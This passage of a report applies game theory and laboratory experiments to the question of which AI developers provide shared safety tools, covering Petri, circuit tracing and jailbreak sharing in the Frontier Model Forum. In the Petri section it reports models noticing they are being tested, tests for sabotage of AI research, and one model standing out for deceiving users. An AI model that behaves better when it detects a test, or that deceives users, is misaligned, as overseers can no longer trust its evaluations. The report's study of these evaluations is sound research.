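All 16 groups with at least 15 members had a volunteer. In equilibrium, about half of the groups of 15 would have had none at the lower cost, and nearly four-fifths at the higher cost. The large groups succeeded because their members took little notice of group size. In a group of 103, 21 percent volunteered, so about 22 people paid €5 each when one would have been enough. *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action* (Franzen, 1995) had already compared one-off decisions across group sizes. According to Kopányi-Peuker's summary, Franzen's 203 participants faced between 1 and 100 other players,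 and they too volunteered more than they would in equilibrium, at rates that did not fall steadily as groups grew.

The groups of three look more like the AI industry, and they did much worse. At the lower cost, 31 percent of people volunteered, and a third of the groups failed because no one did. At the higher cost, only 20 percent volunteered and 59 percent of the groups failed. The equilibrium predicts failure rates of 35 and 72 percent. Its predictions are therefore far off for a hundred players but nearly right for three, at least when the cost is half the benefit.

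### Noise, or different kinds of people?

*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) offers another explanation for the success of larger groups: some people are willing to help and others aren't. The experiment had 80 participants in Copenhagen. In each round, a "victim" started with 20 points and lost one every second until one of the bystanders helped. There were one, two or four bystanders, each with 24 points. Each secretly chose how long to wait before helping, and whoever chose the shortest wait gave up 4 points to help.

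| Bystanders | Would help at once | Would never help | Victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% |

Most people who would have helped at once when alone still helped in a group, but later, as players do in a waiting game when each hopes another will give in first. Being in a group increased waiting much more than it increased refusals to help. If bystanders in groups had merely felt less responsible, more of them should have refused. The pattern was similar when bystanders watched a clock and acted in real time.

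Campos-Mercade classes about 30 percent of the bystanders as selfish. If each bystander had a 30 percent chance of being someone who never helps, and everyone else eventually helped, nobody would help 30 percent of the time with one bystander, 9 percent with two, and less than 1 percent with four. The actual rates were 25, 7 and 2 percent. Random mistakes fit these data less well. A lone bystander has no reason to wait, and 86 percent of lone bystanders either helped at once or never helped.

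*Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* also reports that victims gained from larger groups, in an experiment with a different design. People could give money to a recipient. They gave less often when others could also give, but the recipients ended up better off.

Ginzburg offers a third explanation, that volunteering in a laboratory takes some attention, so a player who intends to volunteer may forget or make an error. With such errors, a larger group can be either more or less likely to succeed, as in the fact-finding model.

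These explanations lead to different expectations about companies. If large groups succeed because of careless choices, a company that reviews its decisions several times should act more as the equilibrium predicts. But reviews should not remove differences between players. One developer may have founders who care a great deal about safety, or a research team that would leave if it couldn't publish, and a single such developer is enough to provide the tool.

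In *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2020) infers from laboratory and field data that one person alone is generally more likely than a group to bring about the good outcome when most people are willing to give something up for it, and less likely when most are not.

We can see why by adding unwilling players to the one-off game with five developers, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance that nobody provides the tool is 13 percent. It stays at 13 percent even if each developer has a 30 percent chance of being someone who would never provide it, because the willing developers volunteer more often. A single developer with no one else to rely on would fail to provide the tool 30 percent of the time, so the group is safer. If the chance of being unwilling were only 5 percent, relying on one developer would be safer than relying on five.

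### Does the best-placed player volunteer?

People don't seem to follow the mixed equilibrium, in which the player with the lowest cost is the least likely to volunteer. Diekmann's students mostly didn't follow it. Healy and Pate (2018), in *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment*, gave players different costs in groups of two and six. According to Kopányi-Peuker, players with higher costs were less likely to volunteer. This result counts against the mixed equilibrium only in the sessions where players knew each other's costs, because the theory predicts the same result when they don't.

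This is good news for safety research. The experiments suggest that if everyone knows which developer has the best interpretability team, the others will leave the research to that developer, which will usually do it.

The best-placed player may not act quickly. With a known deadline, players who reason backwards from the end should conclude that this player will act on the first day. *Volunteering a Public Service* describes a test of this kind of reasoning, in which unequal players could each wait for someone else to take on the costs of coordinating the group. The participants did not treat the predicted strategies as the obvious way to play.

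In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (Babcock and colleagues, 2017), groups of three had two minutes in which any one member could make an investment that benefited all three. In Kopányi-Peuker's summary, 84 percent of the groups succeeded, about two-thirds of them in the last moments. So more than half of all groups went almost the full two minutes without the benefit, and another 16 percent never got it. Waiting cost these players nothing as long as somebody invested in time. Campos-Mercade's bystanders, whose victims lost money every second, acted sooner. Waiting is likewise more harmful when an AI model is already in use. Otsubo and Rapoport, whom Kopányi-Peuker also cites, found that players in groups of nine volunteered earlier than the theory predicts.

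When players move in turn, the order can matter more than who is best placed to contribute. Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, used a best-shot game from an earlier experiment by Harrison and Hirshleifer. One player chose how much of a shared good to supply, and then the other did. If the first player supplied nothing, the second earned the most by supplying four units, which left the first with $3.70 and the second with $0.42. Players who knew each other's payoffs soon settled on this outcome.

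In bargaining experiments, people often reject offers as lopsided as this, even though refusing costs them money. In the best-shot game, the second player mostly accepted the unequal outcome. This supports the worry that a developer can push the work onto a rival by committing first to a small safety budget. However, the laboratory players couldn't retaliate in a later round, while a developer that feels exploited can stop publishing.

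### Repetition, turn-taking and snowdrift

People who play the volunteer's dilemma repeatedly with the same partners often find a better arrangement than each deciding at random whether to volunteer, even in groups larger than two. In *Take One for the Team!*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2016) observed groups of three. When the players had equal costs, they tended to take turns volunteering. When one player had a lower cost, that player tended to volunteer every time, even though this was unfair and nobody had discussed it.

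AI developers could benefit from either taking turns or relying on the cheapest provider, though the second habit leaves the industry vulnerable if that provider changes its mind or runs out of money. Taking turns may be harder for developers than it was in the laboratory, where the tasks were identical in every round and everyone could see whose turn it was. One safety tool may cost ten times as much as another, and a developer that has just paid for the more expensive one may not accept that its rival has done its share by paying for the other.

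Repetition helps in snowdrift too. In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007) compared a repeated snowdrift game with a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found consistently more cooperation in snowdrift. Some players did well in both games with forgiving strategies, returning cooperation and responding to a refusal but not punishing it indefinitely.

The difference fits the payoffs, since a snowdrift player gains by doing the work even when the partner refuses. This also weakens the threat to stop cooperating, because a player who carries it out loses the benefit too. A developer that needs an interpretability tool for its own models can hardly punish a free rider by not building one. It could instead keep the next tool secret, an option the players in these experiments didn't have.

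### Can groups keep up a joint effort?

The best-known experiment on weakest-link goods found that large groups almost completely fail to coordinate. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), each member of a group of 14 to 16 people chose a number from 1 to 7, representing effort. Each player earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number anyone in the group chose, minus $0.10 times their own number.

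Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. This is a stag hunt with seven levels of effort. Everyone choosing the same level is an equilibrium, whichever level it is, because nobody gains by choosing more or less than the others.

Nearly a third of the players started with 7. One cautious member was enough to hold a whole group down, and those who had chosen higher numbers then lowered them to limit their losses. Within a few rounds, the lowest number chosen in every group was 1. Free riding was not the cause, because a player who chose a low number gained nothing at the expense of others who also chose low numbers.

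Pairs did far better. When the same two people stayed together, most of them settled on 7. A player with one partner only has to worry about one other person being cautious, and can bear the loss from choosing a high number for a round or two to show the partner that they could both choose it.

If each of the other developers has a 90 percent chance of joining a reporting scheme, a developer with one partner can be 90 percent sure the scheme will work. With four partners, it can be only 66 percent sure, and with fourteen, only 23 percent. In the stag hunt from the start of this report, where joining costs 2 and a working scheme is worth 10, a developer should join if its confidence is above 20 percent. Confidence is comfortably above that threshold in a group of five developers but barely above it in a group of fifteen. If each developer's chance of joining drops to 70 percent, confidence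 in the group of five falls to 24 percent.

Groups that fail to coordinate can recover. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) let small groups slide into low effort under weak incentives, then raised the reward for coordinating. Effort rose, and a large increase in the reward worked no better than a small one. When they cut the reward again, groups that had reached a higher level of effort mostly stayed there. The increase seems to have worked by giving everyone a reason, at the same moment, to expect the others to raise their effort.

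Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, started with pairs and added people slowly. Some of these groups kept effort high at sizes where groups that started large nearly always collapsed, provided newcomers had seen the group's record before joining. This suggests starting an incident-reporting format with two developers that already trust each other and admitting others once there is a record to show them. Starting with the whole industry at once is riskier, unless someone offers a reward or a guarantee that covers the first months.

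### What happened in a race between players?

None of the games so far makes players compete. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han, reports an experiment in which they do, though they have no shared tool to provide. The experimenters recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the study. Each played a company in a technological race against one other participant.

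In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Only the winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

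Players also earned a little in each round. Each got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Game theorists call this ordering of payoffs Deadlock. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma because the players do better when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe.

The prize and the setback change the payoffs. The next table gives the expected points over a whole race for players who make the same choice in every round.

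| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt |

The race would be a prisoner's dilemma if the maximum risk were between about 13 and 51 percent, but the experiment didn't test any level in that range. In the real task, players could also change their choice during the race, so a player could choose Unsafe once and Safe from then on, stay half a step ahead of a rival that was always Safe, and win with very little risk. Playing Safe whatever the rival does is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels tested.

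The experimenters preregistered two hypotheses, that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels, whereas an evolutionary version of the game, in which successful strategies spread, predicts a fall from 98 percent to 2 percent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the experimenters added later, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

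The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often.

These findings are weaker than the paper's title suggests. They came from searching the data after the planned tests had failed. The effect of falling behind applies when both players have just chosen Safe, and it is statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.11). When a further analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large and narrowly misses significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from these differences.

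People often play repeated games by matching a rival's last move. If developers did the same, one developer's choice, safe or unsafe, would lead others to choose the same way. A developer that wants a slower race might therefore do some good by visibly taking care first. Players in the experiment saw their rival's choice at the end of each round, whereas developers see a rival's released products but mostly not the tests it skipped.

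### Can language models replace the players?

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the human participants with seven language models playing the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time.

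GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54 percent was almost the same as the human one, but it didn't play like the human group. People varied widely, from nearly always choosing Safe to nearly always choosing Unsafe, while each model mostly kept to a narrower range. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models.

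Pham and colleagues also tried races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last, which resembles the human pattern. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the order reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time in the lead and 50 percent in last place. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models.

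A separate check casts doubt on whether every model understands the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model that was not one of the seven, answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Its choices changed with the story around the game when the letter P stood for Safe, but not at all when Q stood for Safe. Stronger models probably follow the race better, but they still differ so much that the results of simulating an industry with language models would depend mostly on which model the researcher picked.

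### Can students stand in for AI companies?

Under the noise model, a group of two to six developers would fail to provide a tool about one time in nine if it costs a quarter of what it is worth to each of them and they all decide at once without talking. If the tool costs half its value or more, results from Kopányi-Peuker's groups of three suggest that developers would fail to provide it between a third and three-fifths of the time. Both predictions are for a single attempt. Developers that can watch one another and try again later should end up without the tool less often, though they may wait a long time for it.

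A participant in the race could earn a bonus of at most £5, and a volunteer in Amsterdam gave up €5 or €8. People can be generous, careless or curious with such small amounts. A company deciding whether to assign twenty researchers to a project for a year will think harder, and its board may ask what the shareholders get in return. This difference in stakes matters most where the laboratory results depend on generosity, as in Campos-Mercade's experiment, in which helpers gained no money, and less for a developer that will use the tool itself.

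*Are Experienced Managers Experts at Overcoming Coordination Failure?* (Cooper, 2006) compared how well students and professional managers led groups out of low effort in a weakest-link game. The managers succeeded faster, mainly because they communicated better rather than because they offered better bonuses. This suggests that student experiments understate how well companies would coordinate in a stag hunt, since their executives can talk to each other. It is little evidence about the volunteer's dilemma, where executives may use those conversations to argue that another company should volunteer.

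The reassuring result about willing and unwilling players also depends on each player's willingness being independent of the others'. That is more plausible for students who arrive separately at a laboratory than for AI companies, which respond to the same investors and the same race. If each of five developers has a separate 30 percent chance of being unwilling, all five are unwilling only 0.2 percent of the time. But suppose there is a 20 percent chance that competition becomes so intense that none of them will spare the staff. The industry then fails to provide the research at least 20 percent of the time, however many developers it has.

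The experimenters also told participants exactly what the good was worth and what it cost. Developers have to guess both, and they may disagree about whether a safety problem exists. Psychologists who study emergencies have found that people sometimes take the inaction of others as a sign that nothing is wrong. Campos-Mercade deliberately ruled this out by telling every bystander how much the victim was losing. Developers could easily make this mistake, each treating its rivals' lack of interest in a failure as evidence that the failure isn't serious.

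The largest gap is that these experiments don't cover a developer deciding whether to help the companies it is racing. In the volunteer's dilemma experiments, a free rider took nothing from the volunteer, so volunteers faced no competitive loss that could turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. The race experiment has rivals but no tool to share. Until someone runs an experiment with both, the laboratory evidence applies best to tools that bring rivals little commercial advantage.

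## What have AI developers shared, and who provided it?

AI developers have repeatedly helped their competitors, which players in the volunteer's dilemma experiments never had to do. The table lists some of the developers' best-known releases and exchanges.

| Date | Provider | What it shared | Who else has used or developed it | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, interpretability components for the open Gemma models | Anthropic | The weights of Gemini |
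| From March 2025 | Members of the Frontier Model Forum | Attacks on models, threats and dangerous capabilities | Other members only | The details |
| May 2025 | Anthropic and Decode Research | Circuit-tracing software | Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI | The weights of Claude |
| October 2025 to May 2026 | Anthropic | Three versions of Petri, an automatic auditor of models | UK AI Security Institute, Meridian Labs | Some internal auditing tools |
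| May 2026 | Anthropic | Natural language autoencoders | Neuronpedia | The weights of Claude |
| Late 2026 | Frontier Model Forum | A scale for rating attacks on models | Open for comment | Nothing stated |

Google and Anthropic give away interpretability tools but don't release the weights of their main products. Outsiders can therefore use these tools to study the internals of Gemma or Llama, but not those of Gemini or Claude.

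### Tools for looking inside models

Anthropic says two people on its Fellows programme wrote the circuit-tracing software. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, put it online. Anthropic had used the software on two small models, one from Google and one from Meta. Anthropic also published results it hadn't yet analysed and invited others to study them.

Other groups soon joined in. By that August, the online version could also analyse a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025). By then, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written a joint article on the method with Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode.

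These organisations divided the work. Google DeepMind trained components for its own Gemma models, Anthropic supported the people who wrote the software, and Decode runs that software for anyone with a browser. This is closer to snowdrift, where providers share the work, than to a volunteer's dilemma, where one provider does all of it.

Such tools have also become much cheaper to build. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) write in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that a new interpretability tool can often be built with a few dollars and a well-written prompt, but that people have trouble finding what others have made. Two teams that each spend $5 building the same tool waste almost nothing, but they may waste much more working out which of fifty similar tools to trust.

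### A test that needs upkeep

Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing how AI models behave, in October 2025. One AI model, the auditor, simulates a situation and watches how the model under test behaves. Another model then reads the transcript and scores it for problems such as deception, flattery and help with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, uses it to check whether models would sabotage AI research.

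Anthropic benefited from Petri before other developers could use it. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Anthropic had already used it to evaluate Claude 4 and in a collaboration with OpenAI, its closest rival. The two companies tested each other's models in 2025. This kind of exchange makes free riding harder because either company can stop if the other doesn't do its part.

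A test loses value when models learn to recognise it, because they may then behave better than they otherwise would. *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how Anthropic tried to make its test scenarios more realistic by rewriting many of them and adding a filter that sends the auditor's implausible moves back for rewriting. For Claude models, the two changes together led to a median drop of 47 percent in signs that the model had noticed the test. However, some models also stopped noticing the planted opportunities to misbehave, so researchers learned less from the test about what those models would have done if they had noticed.

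Anthropic also added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181, and asked outsiders to contribute more. In the games so far, a provider bears *c* once and the good lasts. But a test like Petri needs new work every few months, and a developer willing to build it may not be willing to maintain it for years.

*Petri 2.0* came with a comparison of frontier models. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, while Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, stood out for deceiving users. Anthropic had models from three companies score the transcripts, which should reduce any bias towards its own. Readers still have a reason to doubt the result, because Anthropic benefits when its model shares first place on a test it wrote.

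In May 2026 Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds tools for evaluating AI, so that people across the industry would see Petri's results as neutral. The handover may also reduce Anthropic's maintenance work.

### How much comes from outside the companies?

UK AISI, a government body, lists Petri as an extension of Inspect, the institute's free software for writing and running tests of AI models. Other extensions come from Meridian, Transluce, Arcadia and the institute. Inspect's creator told UK AISI that hundreds of users have contributed to the software. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, built its own testing platform on Inspect.

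Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, already had its own software for this. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* says Apollo spent three months trying out Inspect and then switched. Apollo expected Inspect to gain features that it would have needed months to build itself. It stopped developing its own tool once somebody else provided a good enough one, as a player in the volunteer's dilemma should when another player has already volunteered.

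Inspect Evals is a free collection of tests that run on Inspect. Its users include UK AISI, METR, the RAND Corporation and the US government's testing centre, CAISI. In *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia Impact asked donors for $50,000 to keep the project going while it looked for more varied sources of income, and several grant-makers supported the request. The sum was small for the main users, so one of them could probably have paid it alone, but each could hope that somebody else would.

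Larger grants pay for research at universities and non-profits. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first recipients from the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund. Some of the money comes from the British government's partners, so not all of it is public spending.

The developers' joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, is about a third of that size. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set it up with philanthropic donors in late 2023. It started with just over $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The announcement doesn't give the companies' share, but even if they had supplied all of it, they would have given only about $2.5 million each on average.

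The fund received over 100 proposals in its latest round and awarded more than $5 million to 11 recipients. Four were universities, and the others included Apollo and the research group FAR.AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the fund has made two rounds of grants so far and is reserving the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems.

### What do developers tell only each other?

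In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to exchange some safety information in private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards
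- attempts to break into models or tamper with them
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks

Recipients may use this information only for safety and security, for example to write better tests or to train a model to resist a known attack. This rule should reduce *k*, because a rival may use what it learns to repair its model but not to build a better product. According to the Forum's brief, sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

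By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged information about vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum's *Progress Update* says this helped them make their models safer, but doesn't give figures for how much each company supplied. The six companies may contribute equally, or one may supply most of the material.

Suppose writing up a weakness lowers a member's payoff by 1, and reading another member's report raises it by 2. If all six members contribute one report, each gains 10 from the other five and loses 1, for a payoff of 9. A member that only reads gets 10, so free riding is the better choice in any single round. But if the others then exclude that member, it saves 1 once and loses 9 in every later round.

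The Frontier Model Forum plans to let in other frontier developers and wants to share some tools that are too sensitive to publish. It has also begun to publish its own standards. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help cyberattackers. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover.

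Five of the six members, all except Meta, supplied statements of support. Like any common standard, the scale needs many users. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

AI developers publish some information about misuse of their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists eight OpenAI publications about misuse between February 2024 and October 2025, with titles such as "Disrupting malicious uses of AI". A company has less reason to hide these reports than reports about its own mistakes. They describe how it stopped attempts by hostile governments and others to misuse its models, so publishing them can improve its reputation.

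### What did the companies confirm in September 2026?

On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks. He compared this to the way airlines help each other on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

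OpenAI confirmed the contact, roughly how long it had lasted and its general purpose. Neither Claims Journal nor Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, identifies a tool, test or research finding that one company gave another.

The companies may have been discussing something else. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had quickly supported him. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites unnamed people who said that talks about a standards body had begun before Amodei's appeal. By late September the three companies were planning to launch one themselves, according to Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

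Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a lawsuit that alleges a coordinated slowdown, but an allegation isn't proof of what the companies agreed to. An agreement to slow down would be a move in the race between developers, and a standards body would be an attempt to coordinate. Neither would show that the companies were giving each other research.

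Some competitors feel excluded. Aidan Gomez, who runs the developer Cohere, accused the largest companies of trying to set the rules for everyone else. If three developers cooperate and publish the results, they can produce a public good. If they keep the results to themselves, they produce a club good, which only members can use.

### How concentrated is provision?

All the developer-made open tools in the table come from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI appears in the record through its swap with Anthropic, its reports on misuse and the Forum. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft appear only through the Forum and its fund. This is good evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide a lot, but weak evidence that the others provide little, because a list of well-known tools misses companies that mostly share papers or data.

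Many more companies make contributions that require few resources. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). A developer can borrow ideas from other companies' plans but still has to write its own, so these plans are weak evidence of who would pay for a tool that everyone could use.

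The number of publications depends heavily on what counts as a single publication. Petri has had three versions, which could count as one contribution or three. The joint article on circuit tracing could count once for the field or once for each of its five organisations. The list of OpenAI's misuse reports includes the same title under both May and August 2024, so there may be only seven reports.

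Spending would be a better measure, but the announcements of Petri and the circuit-tracing software don't include their costs. Google described how much data and how many parameters Gemma Scope 2 involved, but not how much it cost. The public figures, such as the £27 million and the $10 million, are for grants to outsiders and exclude what companies spend on their own researchers.

Anthropic also had help providing its tools. People on its Fellows programme wrote the circuit-tracing software, and Petri came out of that programme and MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers. Decode Research hosts the circuit-tracing software, and Meridian Labs now develops Petri. The British government may well be the largest single contributor to the software that runs tests. It doesn't compete with any of the developers, so it has no competitive advantage to lose by sharing.

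### Volunteer's dilemma or private return?

A few developers may provide most of the shared research because they are in an unequal volunteer's dilemma, in which the best-placed developer does most of the work, but large private returns to those developers would explain the pattern equally well.

The two explanations predict different behavior when a rival releases an equally good tool. Suppose a developer gains 10 from having the tool and loses 1 by building it. In the volunteer's dilemma, the developer gets 10 if it relies on its rival's tool and 9 if it builds its own, so it stops building. If building and releasing its own tool also brings a private return of 3, it gets 12 by doing so and continues.

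Anthropic released its natural language autoencoders after Google DeepMind had published Gemma Scope 2, so it clearly hadn't left interpretability to Google. But the two projects do different jobs, and Anthropic may have wanted both. To better test whether developers leave work to each other, we would need two tools that do the same job and would need to know when each developer learned of the other's plans.

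Anthropic's use of its own tools makes the volunteer's dilemma more plausible. It runs Petri on each new Claude model, so it had a reason to build Petri even without credit from outsiders. To have a reason to publish it as well, Anthropic needed a private return or some benefit from safer rivals.

The Fellows programme may provide some of that return by letting Anthropic get to know researchers it might hire. The transfer of Petri to a new owner may also help show what Anthropic gains from sharing. Anthropic should keep contributing scenarios and code if it mainly needs good tests, but lose interest if it mainly wanted the credit.

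Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists open problems, including many that the company would like to see progress on but lacks the capacity to invest in. One is to automatically detect when a strong model behaves in a way that would surprise a weaker one. Anthropic believes nobody had explored this problem.

Such a gap could mean that the work isn't worth doing for any one developer, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or that Anthropic's researchers had higher priorities that year. The first explanation would look less likely if a rival with a similar team took up the problem without a grant, and much more likely if every developer called the problem important for years and none worked on it.

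### Are duplicated tools a waste?

Apollo's experience suggests that some duplication is wasteful. It spent money on software that did much the same job as Inspect, then dropped it once Inspect was good enough. But a developer can't know in advance which of two projects will succeed, so spending on the abandoned one may still have been a reasonable precaution.

Auditing tools are different, because a second tool may find problems that the first one misses. As with refinements to an existing tool, the group may gain from a second tool even when no single developer would pay for it, so calling it a duplicate would understate its value.

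Running both tools on the same models would help show whether the second is redundant. If they flag the same failures, the second is mostly waste, and the developers should have agreed on which of them would build one. If each finds failures that the other misses, the industry may need more tools of this kind. Users' choices are also evidence, since users tend to drop a redundant tool, as Apollo did, but keep using both if each adds something. Anthropic has since connected Petri with Bloom, another of its open tools, because Petri covers many kinds of behaviour and Bloom examines chosen ones in depth.

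### What can secrecy tell us?

Developers have reasons besides competitive loss for keeping safety work private. Whom they tell about the work, and when, can help distinguish competitive loss from the other reasons.

A developer that shares a finding with its rivals but not with the public is probably worried about attackers. If it feared competitive loss, it would be least willing to tell its rivals. The Forum's exchange of jailbreaks follows this pattern, which suggests that *k* is small for such findings, or that the rules on how recipients can use them have made it small.

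A fixed delay before publication suggests a competitive motive, because it gives the developer a head start. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo is an example, though it wasn't limited to safety work. If a developer never discloses a result, outsiders can't tell whether it is a valuable secret or a minor finding that no one had time to write up.

Unpublished work also distorts comparisons between companies. Suppose one developer completes 20 useful pieces of safety research in a year and publishes 5, while another completes 6 and publishes 5. They look equally productive and equally generous, although they are neither. If the competitive loss then rises and the larger producer publishes only 2, it will seem to have cut its research by more than half, even if it still completes 20 pieces. Only someone with access to its internal work could tell that it was sharing less rather than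 doing less research.

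## Who supplies shared safety work in other industries?

Outsiders can't yet measure how much safety research AI developers do or how much of it they withhold. Older industries have longer records of who pays for work that competitors can use, but they differ from AI in ways that affect which game model fits.

| | Possible providers | How failures come to light | Speed of change | Safety regulator |
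|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | Thousands | Anyone can read the code, but flaws can go unnoticed for years | Fast, though core components last for decades | None for most of it |
| Cyber threat exchange | Hundreds | Victims often keep quiet | Very fast | Depends on the industry |
| US nuclear power | Dozens | A serious accident soon becomes public | Slow | A federal commission that can close plants |
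| Frontier AI | A handful | Customers see what models do, but not most tests | New models every few months | New rules that differ by country |

### Open-source software

Anyone may read, change and pass on the code of open-source software. Johnson (2002), in *Open Source Software*, models programmers who each decide whether to write an improvement that all of them could then use. Agrawal (2006), in *If Open Source Code Is a Public Good*, sets out the rule they follow. If the improvement is worth *v* to a programmer and costs *c* to write, and π is the chance that somebody else will write it, the programmer goes ahead only if

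*v* − *c* > π*v*

This is the same comparison between providing and waiting as in the volunteer's dilemma, except that values and costs differ between players. If writing the improvement has a cost of 2, a programmer who values it at 10 should wait once the chance that somebody else will write it reaches 80 percent. A programmer who values it at 4 should wait once that chance reaches 50 percent.

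Agrawal points out that free riding has a benefit here, because programmers who expect somebody else to do the work don't duplicate it. In Agrawal's account of the model, projects that are useful only when complete do best with few potential developers, while projects that can improve a little at a time do best with many. Having few frontier AI developers is therefore less of a handicap for a tool that is useful only when complete than for one that depends on hundreds of small additions.

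OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic between websites and browsers, shows that a shared good can exist and still be underfunded. In April 2014 researchers announced a flaw in it, known as Heartbleed, that had been in released versions for two years. The flaw let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Many of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, but Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote afterwards that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. It had one full-time developer and relied on paid consulting for the rest of its income.

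Within three weeks, about a dozen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, agreed to support a joint fund for OpenSSL and similar projects. Each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. Twelve pledges of $100,000 come to $1.2 million a year, which any of the larger companies could have paid alone.

OpenSSL already existed and seemed to work, so these companies hadn't been waiting for a first volunteer. Most users didn't know how little checking its developers could afford. The problem was that a lone provider stops spending long before the group would want it to. Heartbleed gave every large user a reason to act at the same time, much as a higher reward did for the stuck groups in Brandts and Cooper's experiment.

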